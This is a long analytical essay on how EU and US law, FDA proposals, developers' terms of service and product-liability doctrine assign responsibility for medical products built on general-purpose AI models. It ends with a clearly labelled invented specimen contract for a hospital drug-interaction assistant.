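| Duty | Does a ban on high-risk use remove it? |
|---|---|
| Treating its own general-purpose system as high-risk | Only if all its materials, examples and marketing are consistent with the ban, under the draft guidelines |
| Helping a company that turns its system into a high-risk one | Yes, if the ban is clear |
| Making a written agreement to supply a model for a high-risk system | The Act includes no such exception |
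| Giving Article 53 documents to companies that build on its model | No, and the documents must include the acceptable-use policy |

The exception to the duty to help other companies gives developers a questionable incentive to forbid medical use. A developer that permits medical use has to disclose known failures to a company that adapts its system for hospitals, but one that forbids it doesn't, even if it suspects that hospitals are its customers' main market. A company that ignores the ban still becomes the provider and has to meet the provider's duties without the developer's help. The patients treated using that company's system are the ones most likely to suffer from a failure the developer already knew about.

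Clear bans on medical use could still help if developers enforced them. A developer could add a scope check that detects medical products built on its model, and suspend accounts that break the ban. That would push device makers to negotiate a proper agreement. A ban that the developer never enforces mainly shifts responsibility to its customers.

Selective permission would be harder to classify. CEE Legal Matters describes a hypothetical case in which OpenAI bans the use of ChatGPT to screen job applicants but allows it for a few valuable clients. One answer is that those clients have a different system with a different intended purpose, so the ordinary version would be unaffected. The same question would arise if a developer sold a medical version of its chatbot to a few hospital groups.

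Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, called the rule on changed purposes a potential "massive time bomb" because a company could unknowingly become a high-risk provider through one employee's use of a general assistant. It isn't clear that a single employee's misuse would be enough.

### When the duties apply

The July amendment took effect on July 27, 2026. It delayed the high-risk rules, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that it did not delay the duties on general-purpose models.

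| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53 documents for new models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission fines for model developers | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses that the Act lists directly, such as recruitment | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Article 25 is among the delayed rules, so until August 2028 the maker of the sepsis software can ask for Article 53 documents, but the Act won't entitle it to a written agreement.

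The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the others. The Commission hadn't yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. It refers developers to a voluntary code of practice, but following the code doesn't create a legal presumption that a developer complies.

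Products already on sale get further relief. If the sepsis software reached the market before August 2028, the high-risk rules would apply only after a significant change in its design. According to the recitals to the European Union's amendment, a maker can keep selling the same type and model of product as long as the design stays unchanged. The recitals don't cover cases where the developer replaces the AI model but the device maker changes nothing. The product's behavior might then change more than it would after most redesigns, so a regulator would have good reason to count the replacement as a significant design change.

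### The proposal to move medical devices

Medical devices could still leave this part of the AI Act. Annex I lists the product laws that the Act works alongside, in two sections. The high-risk rules apply directly to products in Section A, which includes medical devices. For products in Section B, lawmakers instead have to write similar requirements into the product laws.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 16, 2025) would simplify the EU's device rules and move medical devices to Section B. The July 2026 amendment moved only machinery, so medical devices remained in Section A.

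The machinery rules show what device makers could lose from a move. The Commission has to add AI requirements to machinery law that reflect a list of the Act's rules, on matters such as risk management, quality systems, monitoring and incident reports. The list doesn't include Article 25. If lawmakers treated medical devices the same way, the maker of the sepsis software would still have to show that the product was safe, but could lose its right under Article 25 to an agreement with the developer. Article 53 would still apply, because it covers models rather than medical products.

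Even in Section A, the Commission can limit duties that overlap with device law, and it must adopt rules on this by August 2, 2027. It can also limit Article 25 duties, but only where device law gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection doesn't fall. Device law is mostly about the manufacturer, so it would be hard to argue that device law already gives a device maker the same claim on a model developer as Article 25 does.

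### Why the US device maker answers for the finished product

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper leaves the job of evaluating the finished device with its manufacturer, even when the device is built on another company's model, according to Covington. This fits the US rule on intended use, which looks at the people responsible for a product's labeling. The device maker chose to detect sepsis and told hospitals so, while the developer offered a model for general use. (A developer that marketed its model for detecting sepsis would be in a different position.)

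This approach also makes practical sense because the device maker writes the model's instructions, chooses which parts of the patient's record the model receives, and decides what the nurse sees. A developer testing the model alone couldn't detect mistakes in any of these steps.

The device maker controls much less of what happens inside the model. Hall Render notes that third-party models can determine refusals, content policies, output format and which version a product uses, and that the company seeking authorization may have limited access to information about them. The FDA has asked how device makers should detect changes to these models. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities.

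A device maker could rerun a fixed set of past cases every day. Suppose the set contains 200 cases of sepsis, and the old version of the model caught 180 of them. The new version misses four of those 180 and catches none of the other 20, for a total of 176. If the new version were just as good overall, each changed result would be equally likely to be a new miss or a new catch, so all four would be misses about one time in 16 (½⁴). If the model normally gives the same answer to the same case, the maker would know that something had changed, but couldn't yet be confident that the model had got worse. And if none of the 200 patients injected drugs, the test would miss the new refusals.

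With advance notice from the developer, the maker would know what to check. The FDA is still considering what the maker should do next. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the possibilities range from recording the change in the maker's quality system to getting FDA authorization first. If a developer withdraws an old model version at short notice, a maker that needs authorization might have to suspend its product while it waits.

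### A master file for models

The FDA's discussion paper suggests a way to involve developers without making them responsible for a device. A device master file lets a supplier give the FDA confidential information about a product, such as a material or component. Companies that use the product can refer the agency to the file without seeing the confidential information themselves. The FDA has asked whether a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File" could do the same for general-purpose models, which it calls foundation models.

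The model's developer, or a company that hosts the model, would submit the file, perhaps as a model card. With the submitter's permission, the maker of the sepsis software could cite the file in its own submission. Depending on what the file included, an FDA reviewer might then learn how the developer trained the model, what the model refuses to discuss and how the developer releases new versions. One file could support many devices, so developers would not have to answer the same questions for each customer.

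Filing wouldn't authorize the model for any medical use. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that device makers would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently. This is sensible because a file about a general-purpose model contains no evidence about sepsis patients. Developers might also otherwise advertise a filed model as "FDA-reviewed".

Confidentiality would probably persuade more developers to take part, but the FDA reviewer might then read about a weakness that the device maker couldn't see. The FDA could ask the maker for more tests, but might have to do so without revealing why. The maker would then know less than the agency about a weakness it has to design around. A public summary of known failures, alongside a confidential file on how the developer built the model, would give both the maker and the FDA the information they need.

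Submitting the file would also be voluntary, and a developer that earns little from medicine may see no reason to do it. A file on last year's model would be of limited use for a product that runs on this year's.

### The argument in the FDA docket

Many comments on the discussion paper were about responsibility. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing health care providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that these companies are best equipped to evaluate the tools they make.

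*ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ATA Action, a telehealth group, also called for manufacturer accountability. The group supported predetermined change control plans and joint federal and state "sandboxes", in which companies try out products under supervision. The AMA, the largest association of US doctors, asked for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation.

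The U.S. Chamber of Commerce drew on feedback from the device manufacturers, health systems and foundation model providers it represents. It wants evaluations to measure performance on specific tasks under a defined intended use, and opposes broad claims of "competency". This would suit model developers, because the company that defines the task would do most of the testing. The Chamber doesn't say this, and its members probably disagree about how much a developer should disclose. Savova's argument for developers in Europe leads to a similar result, since a company that never chose a medical purpose would have little to prove about one.

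The Chamber and the provider groups disagree most about the value of a doctor's review. One of the paper's two axes rates how much harm a wrong output could cause. The Chamber thinks this rating should reflect whether a person reviews the output before anyone acts on it, and how qualified that person is. A maker could then argue that its sepsis software needs less evidence because a doctor checks each warning. But if the doctor's check counts as a safeguard, people will blame the doctor when it fails.

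The evidence supports the provider groups here. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, explanations did little to protect clinicians from the biased model. Regulators could require a maker to show that reviewers catch the product's mistakes before giving it credit for human review. This is compatible with the Chamber's position that human oversight should be "meaningful".

"Developers, not doctors" also leaves open which developer the provider groups mean. In FDA terms, the manufacturer is the device maker, so a call for manufacturer accountability doesn't necessarily cover the company that trained the model. Some hospitals may also build their own tools on another company's model. Such a hospital would employ both the doctors who use the tool and the developers who built it.

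Who is best equipped to evaluate a failure depends on the kind of failure. The device maker is best placed to notice that its software omits a blood test from the data it sends to the model, while the hospital is best placed to notice that it treats more dialysis patients than the maker's trial included. The developer knows when it changes the rules on refusals. It may also be the only company with enough access to the model to investigate whether a written explanation reflects what determined the warning, although the device maker can test this to some extent by changing the inputs. A rule that made one company responsible for everything would give the others less reason to look for the problems they can find most easily.

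### What each route would make a developer say

The table compares what a developer must disclose under each EU duty with what it could disclose in an FDA master file. Product-liability claims by injured patients are a separate matter.

| Route | What the developer discloses | Who receives it | If the information is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53 | Intended tasks, permitted uses, technical details and data sources | Companies that build on the model | The Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
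| Article 25(2), help after a change of purpose | Technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes | The company that made the system high-risk | The authorities can impose fines up to the same limits |
| Article 25(4), written agreement | The information that the parties agree the device maker needs | The device maker | The authorities can impose the same fines, and the device maker may be able to sue |
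| FDA master file | Confidential information about the model, possibly a model card | The FDA | General laws against lying to a federal agency apply, but the FDA has proposed no specific penalty |

The July amendment to the Act introduced fines for breaching the Article 25 duties to help a new provider and to make the written agreement.

None of these routes specifically requires the developer to state how often its model answers medical questions correctly, or how often the model's explanations are faithful. A developer could reasonably object that accuracy depends on the product. It has less excuse for not reporting faithfulness, because researchers already measure that on general questions, although the developer would have to describe the test along with the result.

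In the case of the patient who injected heroin, the Article 53 documents might have mentioned the rules on illegal drugs, but probably only in general terms. The developer might have disclosed the rules to the FDA in a master file without the device maker learning of them. A written agreement could have required the developer to give notice of the update and keep the old version running while the device maker tested the new one. The hospital wouldn't have been a party to that agreement, and may not have known whether it existed.

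## What developers' terms promise and what courts can enforce

A small device maker will probably have to accept a model developer's standard terms. Those terms are contracts in the ordinary legal sense, so they are the closest existing thing to a developer contract, but they place most of the obligations on the customer.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, each publish several sets of terms. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover people who use a chatbot for themselves. Companies that build on the models accept OpenAI's Services Agreement or Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* set out permitted and forbidden uses, and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) add rules for particular products.

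| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Medical use | Not intended for diagnosing or treating any condition | Allowed, with conditions for diagnosis and treatment advice |
| Accuracy | No warranty that outputs are accurate | No warranty that outputs are accurate |
| Human review | Customers may not automate high-stakes medical actions without it | A qualified person must review diagnoses and treatment advice |
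| Explanations | No promise, and customers may not try to extract the model's "protected reasoning" | No promise |
| Changes to the service | Business customers get an email if an update materially reduces what the service can do | The consumer service can change at any time without notice |
| Most that an individual can recover | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater |
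| Most that a business can recover | 12 months' payments, with some exceptions | 12 months' payments, with some exceptions |

The entries on OpenAI's business customers come from the 2025 edition of its agreement. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, records a newer edition that took effect on January 1, 2026.

Google has been stricter with companies that connect products to its Gemini models. In March 2024, its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* barred using the models in clinical practice, to provide medical advice, or in any way that requires a device regulator's clearance or approval. Google still barred clinical practice and medical advice in April 2025. Read literally, these terms would exclude the sepsis software and even a program that only writes up a doctor's notes. In its general terms for generative AI, Google told users in July 2025 not to rely on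 its services for medical advice.

### What customers must do

Anthropic has the most detailed medical rule. A company can use Claude to diagnose a condition, change a treatment or interpret someone's test results. But a qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must review it before the patient receives it or anyone acts on it. The company must also tell the patient that AI produced the recommendation. General information, wellness content and explanations of a diagnosis that a clinician has already given don't need this review.

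The patient in the earlier example asks a chatbot what hemoglobin is and then types in her own result. A company running that chatbot on Claude could answer the first question automatically, but a clinician would have to approve any answer saying that the result meant anemia before she saw it. This review is a safeguard, though waiting for it would remove much of the appeal of an instant chat.

Anthropic's current usage policy took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. Anthropic's earlier announcement, *Usage Policy Update*, limited the high-risk requirements to outputs that consumers see. The current version has no such limit, so it would also cover a sepsis warning that only hospital staff see. Patients can't enforce these requirements, but Anthropic can warn a customer, restrict its access or close its account.

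The policy is less clear about people who ask Claude about their own test results, with no company or clinician in between. It applies to individuals as well as businesses, so a strict reader could conclude that these people are violating it. Anthropic probably doesn't intend that, because it invites subscribers to connect their laboratory results and health records to Claude, as Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital* describes.

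OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* reported. The version in force since November 20, 2026 clarifies that the rule applies to people who build or offer AI tools that give such advice to others, so someone who asks about their own rash doesn't break it.

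But OpenAI itself offers ChatGPT to people with rashes, usually with no professional involved. The company could argue that ChatGPT gives information, not advice that requires a license. A customer could make the same argument about its own tool, and OpenAI would decide whether to accept it.

An older rule in the consumer terms is harder to reconcile with the health feature. Users must not use output about a person for any purpose that could have a material impact on that person, such as making medical decisions about them. OpenAI may have had employers and insurers in mind. But if the rule also covers users' decisions about themselves, it would forbid someone who connects a medical record to ChatGPT from using the answer to decide whether to see a doctor.

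OpenAI sells hospitals a separate product, ChatGPT for Healthcare. Its users must verify the information, exercise independent professional judgment and not rely primarily on the output. They must not use it to analyze medical images, heart traces or genomic sequences. These rules closely follow two of the four legal criteria for non-device decision support. However, the legal criterion on independent review applies to the software, which must make that review possible, while OpenAI's terms place the duty on doctors, who may lack the information they need to check a recommendation.

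A 2024 version of OpenAI's healthcare addendum, an extra agreement for customers that handle patients' data, requires the customer to test the service for accuracy in its own use. IDx, by contrast, had to show that its retinal software worked before clinics could buy it. The addendum also requires the customer to tell its clients about any limitations and to allow only people with the necessary licenses to use the service for health care.

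A customer also needs some freedom to test. Both companies' rules allow a device maker to run a few hundred old sepsis cases through a model and count the errors. But OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing" and attempts to get around its safeguards, and Anthropic requires prior authorization for attempts to break its products' restrictions. The FDA is considering the use of hostile prompts to test whether a product stays in scope, and a device maker might need the developer's permission to run them. A developer that makes its customers responsible for testing should give that permission routinely.

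### What developers promise

OpenAI's only general promise to business customers about performance is that its services will conform in all material respects to their documentation. It disclaims any promise that outputs will be accurate. A customer may therefore have a claim if the model doesn't accept records of the length stated in a technical guide, but probably not if the model processes a whole record and misses the patient's sepsis.

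The promise to email customers about reduced functionality is also limited. Suppose the developer of the model behind the sepsis software had made this promise before tightening its rules on illegal drugs. The developer might consider the change a safety improvement and send no notice, even if the device maker considered it a loss of function. If the developer did send notice, the device maker would have five business days to decide whether to end the agreement, and no right to keep the old version. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* shows the same five-day period in text captured in August 2026. Finding and testing another model in five business days would be very difficult.

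Developers do accept responsibility for outputs in one area, intellectual property. OpenAI and Anthropic agree to defend business customers against claims that an output infringes it, and to cover the cost if the customer loses. OpenAI's protection for customers who build on its models lapses if they ignore its filtering or citation features, modify the output, or should have known the output was infringing.

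This is a trust contract with conditions of use, and it covers tasks that nobody listed in advance. Developers can offer it partly because the harm is financial and doesn't depend much on whether the output is a poem or a product manual. Medical harm depends heavily on the task and the patient, so a similar promise would be much riskier. Still, developers can't claim that it's impossible to promise anything about outputs they haven't seen.

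Anthropic requires business customers to tell their users not to rely on factual statements in outputs without independently checking them. In the sepsis software, that notice would appear beside a risk level that staff are supposed to act on quickly. Unlike an intended-use statement, the notice applies equally to every factual statement, so a nurse can't tell from it which sepsis warnings need the closest check.

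Voluntary documentation has also brought the idea of an "intended use" to AI. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed that developers publish a short record with each model. Under "intended use", the developer lists the main uses, the main users and the out-of-scope uses. The paper compares the out-of-scope entries to warning labels on food and toys. In its example, a program that detects smiles in photographs is intended for light uses such as adding cartoon smiles, and is unsuitable for judging people's emotions.

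Developers of large models now publish documents, often called system cards, that describe a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. A device maker can use them to choose a model, but a test score in a system card isn't automatically a promise to the customer. In OpenAI's service terms, "documentation" means its technical guides for developers, so a customer might struggle to show that the performance warranty covers a figure in a system card.

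### ChatGPT Health

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it emphasized the medical expertise behind the product. More than 260 physicians in 60 countries had contributed, according to MediaPost's *Healthcare AI*. According to The Verge, 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT for health advice. That number has since grown.

Neither number is evidence that the answers are right. The physicians may have greatly improved ChatGPT Health, but a user needs to know, for example, how often it recognizes an emergency or misreads a laboratory result. IDx had to publish comparable figures for its one task. OpenAI's terms give none for ChatGPT Health, and a user who found some elsewhere would still have accepted terms that disclaim accuracy.

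OpenAI says the product isn't for diagnosis or treatment. The law professor Sara Gerke told The Verge that this statement carries a lot of weight with regulators, although the FDA can look beyond a disclaimer to a product's design. In a contract dispute, the statement would make it hard for a user to claim that OpenAI had promised a diagnosis. In a product-liability case, OpenAI could cite it as a warning, while the injured user could cite it as proof that OpenAI expected people to seek diagnoses.

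### Suing on a promise

Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted for sales of goods, a seller's factual claim about a product is an express warranty if it becomes part of the basis of the deal, even if the seller never uses the word "warranty". The claim "detects 90% of sepsis cases in adults" could be a warranty, while "a helpful companion for your health" is probably just sales talk.

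A seller can't easily cancel a specific promise with a general disclaimer. If the two conflict, courts applying the Code must disregard the disclaimer to the extent that applying both would be unreasonable. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid specific claims, since a false accuracy figure in a contract could cost them money and a vague description probably won't. OpenAI also states in its consumer terms that they are the entire agreement between the company and the user, which would make it harder for a user to rely on a claim from a launch announcement.

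A buyer may also have an implied warranty of fitness for a particular purpose. This arises when the seller has reason to know what the buyer wants the product for and knows that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill to choose something suitable. If the maker of the sepsis software explained its product to a developer's sales staff and bought the model they recommended, it would have some basis for a claim, even if nobody promised a particular accuracy.

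Sellers can disclaim this warranty in writing if the disclaimer is conspicuous, which is why disclaimers are often in capital letters. Anthropic tells consumers that it uses capitals "to make sure that you see it". OpenAI and Anthropic both disclaim fitness for a particular purpose, so the device maker would probably lose on this point unless it had negotiated different terms.

The Code may not apply, because customers who use a model over the internet may be buying a service rather than goods. But courts have sometimes applied the Code to software. If a court didn't apply it here, the customer would have to rely on general contract law, and the wording of the terms would matter even more.

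The caps on liability would matter most to business customers. Suppose the device maker paid its developer $200,000 in the past year, and a court orders the device maker to pay an injured patient $5 million. Under the general cap, the device maker could recover at most $200,000, or 4% of its loss. For liability under OpenAI's 2024 healthcare addendum, the cap is higher: $1 million or three times the past year's payments, whichever is greater. Even if that cap applied, the device maker would bear at least $4 million itself. Under either cap, it would first have to prove that the developer broke a promise, and both companies exclude many indirect losses.

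Under OpenAI's 2025 business terms, the device maker might even have to pay OpenAI. Customers agree to cover OpenAI's costs when a third party brings a claim related to the customer's application, so if the patient sued OpenAI and won, OpenAI could ask the device maker to pay. Anthropic asks customers to cover a narrower set of claims, those related to the data they submit or to use that breaks its rules, but these could still include a dispute about a patient's records.

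Consumers face much smaller caps. Under the terms, someone who has paid OpenAI $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240, and someone who uses ChatGPT for free could recover at most $100. A court might refuse to apply these limits to a physical injury. The Code presumes it unconscionable to limit damages for injuries caused by consumer goods, and both companies say their limits apply only as far as the law permits.

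Most users would also have to bring a contract claim against OpenAI before a private arbitrator, unless they opted out within 30 days of opening their account or the claim qualified for small claims court. The terms bar class actions, so people with similar injuries couldn't combine their claims.

A hospital patient has a more basic problem, because she never made an agreement with the developer. The Code gives states three versions of a rule on who besides the buyer can rely on a seller's warranty. The narrowest covers the buyer's family, household and guests, while the broader ones can cover anyone the seller should expect the product to affect. A patient might therefore qualify in one state but not in another. Even if she qualified, her warranty would be no stronger than the buyer's, so she could not rely on one that the developer had validly disclaimed.

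### Product liability

Patients don't need an agreement to bring a product-liability claim, because this area of law protects people injured by a defective product, whether or not they bought it. In the United States the law varies by state, but the injured person generally has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

Before deciding whether a chatbot's answer was defective, a court has to decide whether the answer is part of a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate what they had picked, and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to treat the ideas in the book as a product, but suggested that software might count as one if it failed to produce the result its makers designed it to produce.

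More recently, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims to proceed against a chatbot company to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. A complaint that a chatbot's sentence about chest pain was false resembles the mushroom case, while a complaint that the developer released the chatbot without an adequate check for emergencies is about design.

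In many states, a plaintiff who claims a 'design defect' must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* (2026) records the July suit by the Florida man who says ChatGPT's advice nearly killed him. A plaintiff in his position might argue that a scope check should have recognized the symptoms of a blocked lung artery and directed him to emergency care. OpenAI could reply that a more sensitive check would send too many healthy people to hospital. To decide, a court would want to know how many emergencies the check caught and how many false alarms it caused. The plaintiff would also have to show that he would have followed the better advice in time.

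The developer couldn't win simply by showing that the user ignored the terms. Makers generally have to consider misuse they can reasonably foresee, such as people standing on chairs. OpenAI publishes the number of people who ask ChatGPT about their health, so it could hardly argue that medical questions are unexpected. Ignoring the disclaimer may reduce what a user recovers in some states, but it doesn't make the use unforeseeable.

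A maker can also be liable for failing to warn about a danger it knew or should have known about. Bloomberg Government quotes Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen, who thinks people have some responsibility to understand that the machine isn't their doctor. Most users probably know that a chatbot can be wrong. They are less likely to know that it misses a particular emergency more often than others, and they wouldn't learn it from a general notice that outputs may be inaccurate. A developer whose own tests had revealed such a weakness would have trouble defending a warning that left it out.

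The warning also has to reach the right person. For prescription drugs and many medical devices, US courts usually let the maker warn the doctor, who is supposed to pass on what the patient needs to know. The maker of the sepsis software could defend itself on this basis if it had given the hospital clear warnings. ChatGPT users get the product directly from OpenAI, without a doctor in between, so OpenAI would have to show that the user received an adequate warning.

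The model developer has a better defense when a device maker has built the finished product. US law doesn't usually hold the supplier of a general-purpose component responsible just because another company used it in a dangerous product. The supplier can be liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in designing the finished product and that made the product defective. A developer whose engineers helped adapt a model to detect sepsis would therefore be more exposed to liability than one that only provided access to the model.

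Regulatory approval can also protect a device maker. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's premarket approval of a device blocks many state-law claims that the device should have been safer. A 510(k) clearance generally doesn't provide this protection. A developer that keeps a chatbot outside device regulation avoids the cost of an FDA review but gives up any chance of this defense.

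### The new EU directive

European law is about to become more favorable to people injured by software. Directive 2024/2853 expressly treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and earlier products generally stay under the 1985 rules. A medical chatbot launched in 2027 would therefore come under the new directive, while one already on sale might not until its maker substantially modifies it.

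Under the directive, a product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts consider how the maker presents the product and how people can reasonably be expected to use it. The presentation includes a disclaimer, but also an invitation to upload medical records and an answer that sounds like a diagnosis.

Under the directive, the maker can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person, so a $100 cap would be no defense. Companies can still divide the cost among themselves. A developer could pay a patient and then recover the money from the device maker under their agreement. This could bankrupt a small device maker, but it wouldn't reduce what the patient was owed.

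An injured person can also sue the maker of a defective component, including software. If a fault in the model made the sepsis software unsafe, the patient could sue the model's developer as well as the device maker. She would normally have to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. These powers could help a patient who has no access to the model or its records.

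The distinction between a product and information may still hinder legal claims about chatbots. In *Krone* (2021), a woman had a toxic skin reaction after following a newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that bad health advice didn't make the printed newspaper a defective product. The new directive's recitals also say that information isn't a product.

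A developer could argue that a chatbot's wrong answer is like the horseradish column. The comparison is weak when software works out an answer from a patient's own test results, because the patient is using the software to perform a task, not just reading what somebody wrote. It is stronger for a general question about home remedies. Until the Court rules on a case like this, developers and patients can't be sure which answers the comparison covers.

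### The states' lawsuits

In the United States, public authorities as well as injured users are now putting pressure on OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company on October 14, 2026, after Florida had sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. Among other harms, the complaints describe dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, and a failure to discourage suicide and violence.

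OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. Protections for children would be a poor answer to a claim about medical advice to adults. The states' cases are at an early stage, and their allegations are unproven. They follow a series of private suits, including seven that families and users filed in California in November 2025, with claims including negligence and defective design. Hooper Lundy's *OpenAI Restricts Use of ChatGPT for Medical Advice* notes that OpenAI had changed its usage policy days before the California filings.

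The states haven't accepted OpenAI's consumer terms, so the arbitration clause and the $100 cap shouldn't limit their claims. They also don't need to find a promise of accuracy in those terms if they can show that OpenAI misled the public about safety. The dispute therefore centers on the company's marketing and what its own tests showed at the time. A state could also ask a court to order changes to how ChatGPT handles medical questions for everyone, which would be very hard for a single user to win in arbitration.

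## What a contract on outputs and explanations could say

The terms that OpenAI and Anthropic publish don't include an error rate for any medical task. The companies could fairly reply that they don't know which task a hospital will use the model for. A useful contract would therefore have to split the promises between the model developer, which controls the model, and the device maker, which chooses the task and can test the finished product on it.

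The contract below and its figures are invented. It covers a hospital's AI assistant, built on a general-purpose model, that checks the list of drugs a patient will take home for dangerous interactions. Ibuprofen, for example, can cause serious bleeding in someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin. In the United States, such software might fall outside device regulation if pharmacists could independently review the basis for its warnings, but a hospital could still insist on a contract before buying it.

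### Two layers of promises

The developer promises to share what it knows about the model and to keep the model unchanged long enough that the device maker's tests still apply, but it doesn't promise that the assistant will find interactions.

| Clause | What the model developer promises |
|---|---|
| Fixed version | To run version 7.2 for this customer for 18 months without changing the model, its refusal rules or its built-in instructions |
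| Notice of changes | To give 90 days' notice before withdrawing that version, and to supply the replacement for testing throughout that time. If it must make an urgent security change, to tell the device maker the same day |
| Known failures | To disclose failures that could affect medical products, such as giving the wrong ingredients for brand-name drugs, and to report new ones within five working days |
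| Test results | To supply its own results for version 7.2, and to let the device maker run further tests, including hostile ones |
| Logs | To keep each request and answer for 12 months, with the version and settings, and to release them within two working days of a suspected injury |

The logs clause matters because developers often hold the records a hospital would need to explain a failure, as a lawyer points out in Epstein Becker Green's *Alaap B. Shah Featured in PYMNTS on Building Defensible AI Governance*. These logs contain patients' data, so a hospital might prefer to store them itself and get only the version and settings from the developer. According to Hall Render, the FDA has suggested that developers could put much of the remaining information, including failure modes and commitments about updates, in a voluntary master file.

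The device maker's promises are closer to a medical intended-use statement.

| Clause | What the device maker promises |
|---|---|
| Task, users, patients and inputs | The assistant looks for serious interactions between the drugs on a discharge list. It is for hospital pharmacists, and for adults leaving general wards with a complete electronic list of up to 14 drugs |
| Permitted reliance | Pharmacists may use it as a second check after their own review. A result of "no serious interaction" is not a reason to skip that review |
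| Excluded uses | Children, pregnant patients, intensive care and cancer drugs; choosing doses or replacement drugs; use by patients |
| Error rate | In a test on 1,000 lists, the assistant answered 800 and got 16 wrong (2%, but the true rate could be as high as 3%). It missed a serious interaction in 12 of the 100 answered lists that had one (12%, but possibly as high as 19%) |
| Scope check | If the patient is excluded, a drug is unfamiliar or a dose is missing, the assistant shows "not checked" with the reason and passes the list to a pharmacist. In testing, it stopped 190 of 200 lists that were out of scope |
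| Monitoring | Each month, two pharmacists review 200 randomly chosen answered lists without seeing the assistant's results |
| Suspension | The assistant stops answering if 10 or more of those 200 results are wrong, or if the model changes before the device maker has retested the product |
| Remedy | The device maker tells the hospital which past lists to recheck, pays for the work and refunds its fees for the period. It accepts liability for injuries that a breach of these promises causes |

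Some evidence supports the reliance clause. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* cites a crossover study by Ong and colleagues in which a language model and a physician together detected more medication errors than either did alone.

The error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model on the records of 277 patients in north-west England. A clinician judged that 206 of them had a prescribing problem that needed action. The model flagged all 206, along with 12 of the other 71, so by this count it was wrong about 4% of patients. But it got everything right, including what to do about the problem, for only 130 patients, so by this stricter count it was wrong about 53%.

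In the specimen, a result is wrong if the assistant misses a serious interaction or reports one that the reviewing pharmacists reject. The pharmacists review the lists without seeing the assistant's results. This is because the clinician in the English study saw the model's output, which Normand and colleagues think probably inflated the agreement. Another option is to compare the assistant with existing software. *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues, 2026) used a commercial interaction checker as its reference. That is cheaper, but if the model finds a real interaction that the checker lacks, the comparison counts it as a mistake.

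The limit of 14 drugs also reflects the English results. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's output averaged 0.83 for patients on up to four drugs and 0.65 for those on 15 or more. The limit is awkward, though, because it excludes patients on many drugs, who probably most need a second check.

The limit of ten errors in 200 is a compromise. If the true error rate stayed at 2%, chance alone would produce ten or more errors in under 1% of months. If the rate tripled to 6%, each monthly review would have about a three-in-four chance of triggering a suspension. A limit of seven errors would catch more deterioration, but it would also suspend a sound product about one month in nine. The reviews would take two pharmacists a combined 67 hours or so a month, if each spent ten minutes on every list.

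A public hospital in the EU could start from the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a working document that doesn't represent an official position. The clauses require the supplier to test the system before delivery against thresholds set in advance, keep logs, give staff a way to stop the system, and correct any breach immediately. The buyer can audit the supplier once a year, and a supplier that doesn't fix defects in time is in default.

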